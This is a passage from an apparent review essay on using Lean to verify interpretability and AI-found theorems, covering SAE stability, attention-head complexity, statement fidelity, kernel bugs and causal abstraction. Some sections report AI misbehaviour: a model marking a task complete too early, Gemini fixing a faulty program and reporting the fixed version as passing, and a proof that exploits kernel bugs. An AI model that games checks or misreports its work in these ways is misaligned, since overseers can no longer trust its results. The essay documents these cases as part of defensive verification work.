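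*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes similar problems in an algebra project, where formalisation exposed gaps that several AI reviews had missed. The first complete Lean version turned out to rely on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. In that project, further work removed those hypotheses.

Missing assumptions are not unusual either. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal that people translated into Lean. AI audits found that seven of the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The audits also found mistakes in the translations of 11 other theorems.

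*KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks statistics papers with Lean, distinguishes false statements from true ones whose proofs have gaps. For Nelson and colleagues, the error was in the proof, but fixing it required changing the theorem's assumptions.

### Unproved mathematics entered as axioms

Nelson and colleagues put the unformalised step into the theorem's hypotheses. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) instead enters such results as axioms. LeJEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as nearby video frames. It pulls the two representations together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. The paper's main theorem is that if the world's hidden variables are Gaussian and change in a certain way, the best possible encoder recovers them up to a rotation.

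The Lean project contains no `sorry`, but it declares several mathematical results as axioms. Many are textbook facts that Lean's library either lacks, such as properties of Hermite polynomials, or has in a form that does not fit the project. Others are closer to the paper's own argument. For the theorem about imperfect encoders, one axiom splits the encoder's error into a linear and a nonlinear part, and another bounds the linear part. This leaves Lean to check a bound on the nonlinear part and some algebra.

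Axioms are easier to find than hypotheses because `#print axioms` lists them, but a false axiom does more damage. Klindt and colleagues reduce the risk by listing all their axioms and mentioning them in the main text.

### Stability in experiments

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a standard SAE, adding them one at a time. AbsTopK allows negative values in the code. iSAE adds a training penalty for dictionaries that violate aRIP. iSAE-ME replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. They trained each version with several random seeds.

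The synthetic data came from 4,096 known features, combined at random into lists of 768 numbers. The real activations came from Pythia-160M and DINOv2, an image model. All the SAEs had 4,096 features, with 40 active per input on real activations. Each table cell gives the mean squared reconstruction error, followed by the overlap (Jaccard index) between two runs' active features.

| SAE | Synthetic | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
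|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK) | 0.447 / 0.113 | 0.166 / 0.398 | 0.217 / 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 / 0.487 | 0.177 / 0.631 | 0.235 / 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.318 / 0.487 | 0.179 / 0.526 | 0.237 / 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 / 0.997 | 0.148 / 0.375 | 0.191 / 0.356 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable, though its overlap is 0.873 on a harder synthetic set that groups similar features together. On real activations, it has the lowest error but also the lowest overlap. An overlap of 0.375 means two runs share roughly 22 of their 40 active features, compared with about 31 for AbsTopK on Pythia.

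On real activations, iSAE is more stable than the standard SAE but has higher error, while iSAE-ME has lower error but is less stable. The abstract presents the new SAEs as better than the standard one on both measures.

The evidence for the aRIP penalty is mixed. On Pythia, adding it reduced the overlap from 0.631 to 0.526 when the SAE's own encoder computed the codes. But when Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoder and computed codes from the dictionary with a standard algorithm, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. The increase fits the theory, in which a better-conditioned dictionary makes codes easier to recover.

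### Do the trained SAEs satisfy the theorem's conditions?

The theorem can explain the stability of a trained SAE only if the SAE satisfies its conditions. The paper does not put its measurements into the accuracy condition, but the calculation is short. The condition is

*ρ* ≤ √(1 − *δ*)/4.

The most favourable case is *δ* = 0, which makes *α* = 1. With *k* = 40, *ρ* is then 3 · 2√40 · *ε*/*ζ*, or about 37.9*ε*/*ζ*. This is at most 1/4 only if *ε* is at most about 0.0066*ζ*.

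We can compare this with the experiments only if the units match. The main text uses *ε* for a bound on the squared error, while the formal statement in the appendix uses it for the length of the error. The tables report mean squared errors for inputs that Nelson and colleagues scaled to length 1. The square roots of the four Pythia figures run from 0.38 to 0.42.

The diversity *ζ* cannot exceed the length of the codes, which is about 1 for inputs of length 1. Even with *ζ* = 1, the smallest error on Pythia is about 58 times too large. The theorem also requires an error bound that holds for almost every input, and the largest error is at least as large as the root mean square error. The averages in the table therefore show that the condition fails, though small averages would not have shown that it holds.

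With the measurement as a hypothesis, Lean can check this conclusion too:

```lean
theorem condition_fails (ε ζ : ℝ) (h1 : 3/8 ≤ ε)
    (h2 : ζ ≤ 2) (h3 : 37 * ε ≤ ζ / 4) : False := by linarith
```

In English, the accuracy condition cannot hold if the error is at least 3/8 and the diversity is at most 2. The hypothesis `h1` is still a premise that comes from measurement.

The favourable case, *δ* = 0, is also impossible, because all 4,096 features would have to be at right angles to each other and a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 such directions. To measure how far a dictionary is from this ideal, Nelson and colleagues take a set of 80 features, calculate how much the dictionary stretches codes in 80 different directions, and average the squared deviations from no stretching. For iSAE on Pythia, the result is 0.114. The theorem needs the largest deviation to be below 1, and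 this average doesn't determine whether it is. If all 80 deviations were equal, each would be about 0.34, but if one direction accounted for nearly all of the total, its deviation would be about 3.

For comparison, the same average for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.10, close to iSAE's figure, and the largest deviation is about 0.75. Using *δ* = 0.75 in the accuracy condition lowers the limit on *ε* from 0.0066*ζ* to about 0.001*ζ*.

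The repaired proof also derives the diversity *ζ* from volumes, which gives a value far below the true diversity when *k* is large. An ideal batch of 40 codes, all of length *R* and at right angles to each other, has a true diversity of *R*. The proof divides the volume that the batch spans, *R*⁴⁰, by (√40 · *R*)³⁹, which gives about 6 × 10⁻³² *R*. With that value, *ε* would have to be around 10⁻³³, far below the rounding error of the arithmetic that SAEs run on. Measuring diversity directly might give a much larger *ζ*, but it would require inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, which is the assumption about pairs that Nelson and colleagues wanted to avoid.

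Even an SAE that only just met the accuracy condition would get a weak guarantee. With *δ* = 0 and *ρ* = 1/4, matched features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.875, which is useful. But the bound on the difference between codes is about 3.2, which is uninformative because two codes of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.2 would require an *ε* of about 0.0004, even with *ζ* = 1.

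The SAEs may still be stable, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME's root mean squared error of about 0.03 is also above the limit, yet its runs agree almost perfectly. For Pythia and DINOv2, all the evidence about stability comes from retraining the SAEs and comparing the results. Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining disagreement comes from optimisation, which their theorem does not model.

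## Theorems about attention heads found and formalised by an AI model

Nelson and colleagues had a finished proof before they began to formalise it with AI assistance. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found several theorems about attention heads, proved them in ordinary mathematical language and then wrote them in Lean. The researchers posed the question and reviewed the statements.

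In an experiment on a small transformer trained on modular addition, a linear probe could read parity (odd or even) almost perfectly from the attention heads' combined output, but only weakly from any single head. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore asked whether a single head is too limited to compute parity.

### Head complexity

The theorems are about a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. Its input is *n* bits followed by a fixed query token. Each head takes a weighted average over all positions and adds its result to the residual stream at the query token. A linear readout then turns the residual stream at that token into a single score, and the model outputs 1 if the score is above a threshold.

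Let *f* be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of *n* bits. Its head complexity *H*\*(*f*) is the smallest number of heads a model needs to compute *f* correctly on every string. The weights can be any real numbers, and the model can be as wide as necessary.

The matrices in an attention head make this hard to analyse directly, but bits allow a large simplification. Before the head rescales its weights to sum to 1, the weight of position *i* is some positive number *ρᵢ* if the bit there is 0, and *αρᵢ* if it is 1. Both cases fit the formula *ρᵢ*(1 + (*α* − 1)*xᵢ*), which is linear in *xᵢ*. The same is true of the weight multiplied by what the position adds to the score, because any quantity with one value at 0 and another at 1 lies on a straight line. The head divides the sum of the second quantity by the sum of the first, so its contribution to the score is

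(*A*₁*x*₁ + … + *A*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*) / (*C*₁*x*₁ + … + *C*ₙ*x*ₙ + *d*).

The denominator is always positive because it is a sum of positive weights. Viswanathan and colleagues also prove a converse. If the coefficients meet certain sign conditions, some head produces the ratio, and *H* heads can produce any *H* such ratios at once. They can therefore restate a question about matrices as one about sums of fractions.

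### Parity of *n* bits needs *n* heads

The parity of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With one head, the score minus the threshold is a constant plus one fraction. Multiplying by the positive denominator keeps the sign and leaves an expression of the form *t* + *ax*₁ + *bx*₂. This has to be positive for 10 and 01 but not for 00 or 11, which is impossible:

```lean
theorem one_head_fails (t a b : ℝ)
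    (h00 : t ≤ 0) (h11 : t + a + b ≤ 0)
    (h10 : 0 < t + a) (h01 : 0 < t + b) : False := by linarith
```

The first two hypotheses add up to 2*t* + *a* + *b* ≤ 0, and the last two to 2*t* + *a* + *b* > 0.

Two heads are enough. Let *k* be the number of ones, and set the threshold at 6.5:

| Input | *k* | First head, 48/(*k* + 2) | Second head, −18/(*k* + 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 24 | −18 | 6 |
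| 01 or 10 | 1 | 16 | −9 | 7 |
| 11 | 2 | 12 | −6 | 6 |

The LessWrong post *how many attention heads do you need to do xor 3* describes a more intuitive solution in which one head detects zeros and the other detects ones. Both contribute only when the input is mixed.

For *n* bits and *H* heads, multiplying the score by all the denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most *H* that is positive exactly where the parity is 1. A small adjustment to the threshold ensures that it is never zero on an input. Reordering the bits doesn't change their parity, so the polynomial's average over all orderings is still positive where the parity is 1 and negative where it is 0. This average depends only on *k*, the number of 1s, and its degree in *k* is at most *H*. Parity flips each time *k* goes up by one, so the average crosses zero *n* times between 0 and *n*. A polynomial of degree *H* has at most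 *H* roots, so *H* is at least *n*. A construction like the one in the table shows that *n* heads are enough.

The same reasoning covers every function that depends only on the number of ones in the input. The head complexity of such a function is the number of times its output changes as the number of ones goes from 0 to *n*. Majority changes once and needs one head, while "exactly one of these three bits is 1" changes twice and needs two. For other functions, the polynomial argument can give a number lower than the true head complexity. Viswanathan and colleagues present a ten-bit function that a polynomial of degree 2 can represent but two heads cannot.

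### Ten hours of work by GPT-5.6 Sol

The researchers worked hard to specify the attention model and the question. In their prompt, they told GPT-5.6 Sol to assume that a complete answer existed, to keep pursuing several approaches, and to work for at least eight hours. In preliminary runs, when they gave it only a goal, it had stopped early and marked the task as complete.

In the run the researchers describe, GPT-5.6 Sol had no web search or human help. It tried 13 families of approaches and tested candidate formulas on small cases. After 9 hours and 38 minutes, it delivered the theorems with written proofs. The researchers then asked for a Lean version, which took another 22 minutes. An earlier run had already found the results, but GPT-5.6 Sol had no access to that run.

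The search for the ten-bit function was the researchers' idea. After GPT-5.6 Sol found a 128-bit example in under seven minutes, the researchers kept asking for smaller ones. They also chose which theorems to publish, checked that the Lean statements matched the intended claims, and reorganised the code.

Other researchers reached some of the same results at about the same time. Viswanathan and colleagues report that Hsu and Xu found the rule for functions of the number of ones in a model without positional information. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye proved that parity needs exactly *n* heads and that almost every function of *n* bits needs a number of heads that grows nearly as fast as 2ⁿ. This agreement supports the parity theorem independently of Lean.

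### From the theorem back to the trained model

The one-head argument also works for the modular-addition model, which receives two numbers instead of a string of bits. Suppose the probe must detect whether *a* + *b* is odd. Each number occupies its own position, so multiplying the score by the denominator gives an expression of the form *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). Trying 0 and 1 for each number gives the same contradiction as before, so no choice of weights lets a linear probe on one head classify every pair correctly.

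However, the theorem rules out only a perfect probe. A probe that answers "odd" unless both numbers are even is right on about 75% of pairs, and one head can support such a probe. If the best probe on a trained head were right only 60% of the time, the limits of the architecture would not explain the shortfall from 75%.

The theorem shows that two heads *can* represent parity, but it doesn't describe training, so it also doesn't explain why the combined heads carry parity in a model whose task was to add. The probe shows that parity is readable, but not that the model uses it.

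The theorem's assumption of unlimited width strengthens the impossibility result, which therefore also covers narrower models. It weakens the positive result, because a trained model may be too narrow for the construction. Leaving out the MLP matters a great deal, because one head can count the ones and an MLP can then compute parity from the count, so a full transformer doesn't need *n* heads. The formula for a position's weight doesn't apply in later layers, because each position already contains information from the others.

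Unlike the accuracy proofs for individual trained networks, these theorems cover every possible setting of the weights. Viswanathan and colleagues don't claim that the result transfers to trained models at scale. They suggest using it to ask whether the architecture forces a model to spread a computation over several heads or training happened to produce that solution.

### Reviewing the statement

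A proposal to fund the project, posted on the grant-making site Manifund, warns that automated research tends to produce results that look compelling but are wrong. It argues that requiring every proof to pass Lean's kernel removes this problem for mathematical claims. This is true of the proofs, but an AI model can also write the wrong theorem statement, and the kernel doesn't check whether a statement is the intended one.

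The definition of head complexity is easy to get wrong. It should require a single choice of weights that works for every input. If the Lean version instead let the weights depend on the input, parity would need no heads, because the threshold could be chosen after seeing the input. Lean would still accept a proof that *n* heads are enough, but nobody could prove that fewer are not enough. Proving both claims therefore also tests the definition.

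A statement that is accidentally too strong is often false, and a failed proof attempt is a warning. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised statistical learning theory, had three false statements that survived repeated AI review. The AI agent kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and proposing bigger rewrites until a human found counterexamples.

A proof can pass every check even when its formal statement is weaker than intended. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately weakens Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The weakened statement tests whether two primes add up to 20 by subtracting 20 from their sum and checking that the result is zero, so it accepts 3 and 3. All six kernel checks accepted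 the proof.

Sometimes the Lean theorem is correct but differs from the one in the paper. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, and in about 38 cases it did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

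In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, Dougherty and von Hippel (2026) warn about a related failure, in which an AI model simplifies the object it is supposed to study. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it passed. An AI model asked about a real transformer could drop layer normalisation and prove a theorem about the simplified transformer. Viswanathan and colleagues guarded against this by defining the attention model in a separate file that did not change during the run.

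Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, Lean can verify it without checking the published proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They report that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a margin

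In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The "proof" is a few lines long, and Lean 4.33.1 displayed its usual check marks beside it. Anthropic's genuine formalisation of the theorem is 13 million lines long.

The trick relies on `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a yes-or-no question by running compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom. Lean's function for extracting part of a string had a logical definition and compiled code that disagreed. For a one-byte piece at an enormously high position, the definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows.

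The kernel worked correctly, but it had received a false axiom. Printing the theorem's axioms exposes the problem, because the list contains the three standard axioms and a fourth created by `native_decide`. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. The repair is in version 4.34.

Lean's kernel is slow, so anyone who wants to replace a measured premise about an SAE with an exact computation will be tempted to use `native_decide`. The Lean Language Reference says that external checkers cannot recheck such proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

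### Lean's comparator

A Lean file can define its own notation and run programs while it compiles, so a theorem can look right on the screen and mean something else. Dougherty and von Hippel give an example from another proof assistant, ACL2, in which a command lets the user redefine addition and prove 1 + 1 = 3. They argue that people should review AI-written proofs on the assumption that the AI may cheat to get a reward. The Lean Language Reference now likewise classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator.

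To use Lean's *Comparator*, a person writes the theorem in a trusted file with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI model supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator compiles that file in a sandbox, where it cannot tamper with the rest of the computer. It then checks that the statement and every definition it depends on are identical in the two files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

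This protects a statement that somebody has already reviewed, but it does not show whether the statement is right. The protection is weaker if the trusted file leaves a definition for the AI to fill in. For example, an AI asked to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an answer of its choice could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself. For head complexity, a person would have to fix the definition of "representable with *H* heads" before the proof is checked.

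### Bugs in the kernel

Comparator still relies on the kernel, which accepted an invalid proof in July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture (that halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers *N* with 3*N* + 1 always leads to 1). The proof contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. The same bug could let a false theorem through comparator, according to the *Lean 4.32.2* release notes (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

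The proof also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the week-old version that checked the proof had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Those bugs turned up in a deliberate search, not in a published proof, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors that the first misses.

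Dougherty and von Hippel had predicted in January that AI models would increasingly exploit such flaws. Lean's developers have since made this harder. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The AI model Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche. A Rust translation, con-ron, makes it unlikely that one compiler bug would affect both.

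Viswanathan and colleagues used Lean 4.31.0, which predates the July fixes, and left checking with comparator to future work. The risk is small, because the Collatz bug could be reached only by sending unusual declarations directly to the kernel, and other researchers have proved the parity result separately. Rechecking the proofs with comparator and several kernels would reduce the risk further. Readers would still have to rely on the Lean expert who read the Lean definitions to judge whether they match the attention layer in the paper.

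## Exact definitions of a correct explanation, and a proof that one is too permissive

Proving that an explanation of a network is correct requires a definition of "correct". Most of the theorems so far don't cover the claim that the model *uses* some mechanism, which appears only in the surrounding text. Researchers have proposed exact definitions for that claim, and mathematicians can study these definitions before anyone measures a network.

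### Causal abstraction

One such definition is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It has three ingredients:

- A high-level algorithm, with a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others.
- A map *τ* from the network's activations to the values of those variables. Each variable has its own group of activations, and the map may ignore some activations altogether.
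- Agreement under interventions. If an edit *I* to the network corresponds to an edit *ω*(*I*) to the algorithm, then *τ*(network after *I*) = algorithm after *ω*(*I*).

The equation means that editing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as editing the algorithm and running that. CompCert's proof also matches the states of two programs, but only while both run normally, whereas this match must also hold when someone changes a value partway through. This requirement is meant to capture what it means for the network to "use" a variable. If it does, changing the variable should change the output in the way the algorithm predicts.

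In practice, researchers mostly test interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They replace the activations for one variable with those from a run on another input, then check whether the output matches the algorithm's after the same swap. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

### Two ways to add three numbers

For example, a network could add *x*, *y* and *z* using two hidden neurons, *h*₁ = *x* + *y* and *h*₂ = *z*, and output *h*₁ + *h*₂. Algorithm A adds *x* and *y* first, then *z*, while algorithm B adds *y* and *z* first, then *x*. Both always give the right total, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

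Now we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and swap in values from a run on 4, 5, 7. Under algorithm A, the first sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the total becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Copying *h*₁ into the network also gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the algorithm and the network agree.

Under algorithm B, the first sum becomes 5 + 7 = 12 and the total becomes 1 + 12 = 13. Copying *h*₁ gives 12, copying *h*₂ gives 10, and copying both gives 16, so B fails. No other map would work either, because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 both produce the hidden state (3, 3), although *y* + *z* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

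Suppose the network also has a third hidden neuron, *h*₃ = *x*, which the output ignores. Algorithm A still passes, but now B passes too, if the map may combine neurons. Let *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ stand for B's first sum and *h*₃ for *x*. To set the first sum to 12 while *h*₂ stays at 3 and *h*₃ at 1, the edit has to change *h*₁ to 10. The output is then 13, as B predicts. Lean can check this for all numbers at once:

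```lean
theorem rival_passes (x z t h : ℝ)
    (edit : h + z - x = t) : h + z = x + t := by linarith
```

Here `h` is the edited value of *h*₁, and `t` is the value the edit gives B's first sum. The conclusion is that the network outputs what B predicts. The theorem is correct, and B satisfies the definition exactly, yet no neuron in the network holds *y* + *z*.

### Six axioms for an interpretation

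An interchange intervention compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, want a definition that also compares the steps in between. They treat an explanation as a program with one step for each component of the network. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. They then propose six axioms:

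| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After any number of steps, the program's state matches the network's translated state |
| Component equivalence | Each step matches when it starts from the network's own previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the first several components with the program's steps leaves the final answer unchanged |
| Component replaceability | Replacing any single component leaves the final answer unchanged |
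| Strong derivability | A compiler that preserves meaning turns the program into exactly this network |
| Weak derivability | Such a compiler turns it into a network with the same architecture |

The first four axioms allow exceptions on a fraction *ε* of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues check these statistically, by counting mismatches on test inputs and computing a 95% upper limit on *ε*. They state the two derivability axioms informally and leave them for future work, because testing them would require a compiler from explanations to networks.

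The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 components is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every component looks accurate on its own, but the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

One test case was a small transformer that classifies logic puzzles as solvable or unsolvable. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "*a* or not *b*", and at most five true-or-false variables. According to the explanation, the first block processes the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block then respond to puzzles that can be solved by particular assignments of true and false to the variables. If any of these neurons is active, the model classifies the puzzle as solvable. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules for when the neurons become active. The percentages are upper limits on the error.

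| Part the explanation covers | Internal states differ | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Everything up to the 34 neurons, detailed rules | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Everything up to the 34 neurons, simple rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple rules describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the model's answers better, so the two kinds of axiom favour different explanations.

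The results also depend on how Palumbo and colleagues translate between activations and symbols. The 0.004% figure rises to 84.9% if "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *a*" count as different clauses. When translating symbols back into activations, they set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without this amplification, the detailed rules change the final answer on up to 24.9% of puzzles instead of 1.3%.

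In the second test case, Palumbo and colleagues tested the earlier angle-based explanation on a modular-addition transformer, this time with modulus 113. The explanation matched on every test input, which gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the error. For the second component, however, they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead compared the states rounded to one decimal place, the error was 100%. They acknowledge that the looser comparison limits what the equivalence axioms can establish about the model's internal behaviour.

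This model has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so an exact count could replace the statistical estimate. A person would still have to decide which states count as equal.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

The adding network had two rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations pass standard tests on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks computes XOR, the parity of two bits, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

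They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron can be read as OR if "on" means above 0.5, or as AND if it means above 1.5. The circuits had 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

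Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that match it under interchange interventions. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Some of these readings place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the totals overstate the number of different algorithms that pass.

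In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one extra neuron. They point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for people who only want to predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions. But an auditor who wants to know what a model is computing needs more than the ability to predict or control it.

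### A theorem that matches any algorithm to any network

The map in the adding example was a simple linear formula, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. It allows any one-to-one relabelling of the activations in a layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

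- One can list the possible inputs, as one can with strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem then states that *every* algorithm for the task agrees with the network under all interchange interventions, given a suitable map.

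As a toy version of the proof, suppose a layer has two neurons, each with a value from 0 to 9. One input produces the state (3, 7) and another produces (5, 2). The map relabels these as (37, 37) and (52, 52). Each coordinate now identifies the whole state, and therefore the input, so the first coordinate alone is enough to look up the value of any variable in any algorithm.

An interchange intervention copies the first coordinate from one run to the other, which gives (52, 37). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map can assign it to any unused activation. The pair identifies both inputs, which determines the algorithm's answer after the swap, so the map can use an activation that makes the network give the same answer. Doing this for every possible pair makes the network agree with the algorithm on every swap.

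The full proof does this layer by layer. It never runs out of unused activations, because a neuron's value can be any real number. (A real computer has finitely many values, but a layer of 768 numbers with 16 bits each still has 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible states.)

In this construction, whoever builds the map has already worked out the algorithm's answers and stored them in it, so a perfect match is no evidence for one algorithm over another. A proof in Lean that a network satisfies unrestricted causal abstraction, faithfully formalised, would be correct but uninformative. The conclusion is too easy to satisfy, whereas the vacuous theorems discussed earlier had hypotheses that were impossible to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues could prove that the definition is this permissive without measuring a trained model.

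### Untrained models that pass

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples. The most complex maps were invertible neural networks.

In one task, a language model must complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but a complex map could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment reached 100% accuracy even with untrained, randomly initialised models.

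These models do not solve the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption, and the experiment covers a case the proof does not. The natural explanation is that the map itself learned to do the task.

Training did not always find a map. In a second task, a small network compared two pairs of vectors and reported whether both pairs matched or both differed. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, a complex map achieved over 80% accuracy on an untrained version of this network. But for an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50%, even on the trained network. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a map that was too small.

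Tests of feature labels have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia-style models with random weights. In many settings, the feature labels and reconstructions scored about as well as those from trained models. This may be because a random network still receives real text, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word that the network has learned nothing about. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline. They found this weakness in the scores by experiment, whereas the weakness of unrestricted causal abstraction follows from its definition.

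### Limits on the map

The most common repair is to allow only linear maps. A linear map cannot assign mixed states one at a time, because its values on a few activations determine its values everywhere else. This blocks the construction in the proof. The restriction also helps with the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues, who discuss a network that stores 1/*x* but is explained as storing *x*. The explanation passes if translations are unrestricted but fails if they must be linear, because the points (1, 1), (½, 2) and (¼, 4) do not lie on a straight line.

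Linear maps gave more sensible results in the experiments too. On the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

Allowing only linear maps can still be too permissive, since B passed with one in the adding network. Sutter and colleagues used a narrower class of maps, which can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. No map of that kind makes B match exactly, but whether B passes a test that rounds to whole numbers depends on the scale of a neuron that the network doesn't use. If that third neuron holds 10*x* instead of *x*, a rotation gives an output of 12.97 where B predicts 13, so B would pass.

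Allowing only linear maps could also reject correct explanations, if networks store some variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that do this, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, but a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it.

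Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case. They also suggest requiring the map to work on new data. When the training and test sentences used different names, accuracy on the name task was low, which showed that the map was partly memorised. But the maps for untrained models had passed an ordinary held-out test, so this requirement works only if the new data differ from the old in the right way. It also replaces the mathematical claim that a map exists with the empirical claim that a map learned from some sentences works on others.

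Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state which edits they allow and which explanations those edits cannot distinguish. Two explanations can match under one set of edits and differ under another. For the three-neuron adding network, the honest claim would be "A or B, given swaps and linear maps". That is weaker than "the network uses A", but Lean could check it.

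### What formalising these definitions would involve

Geiger, Palumbo, Sutter and their colleagues write their definitions in ordinary mathematical notation and argue from them on paper. Small instances like the adding network are easy to put into Lean. The permissiveness theorem would take more work, and formalising it would require a decision about one of its assumptions.

Sutter and colleagues interpret their second assumption to mean that a layer loses no information about the input. This is enough if all of an algorithm's variables are in one layer. If they are spread over several layers, the proof also needs *edited* activations to remain distinct as they pass through later layers. The assumption does not guarantee this, because a ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, and ordinary inputs might never produce either value. Assuming that every layer keeps all activations distinct would close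 the gap, but far fewer networks satisfy that condition. In Lean, the author would have to choose one version, and this step would not compile with the weaker one.

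## How much confidence does formalising add?

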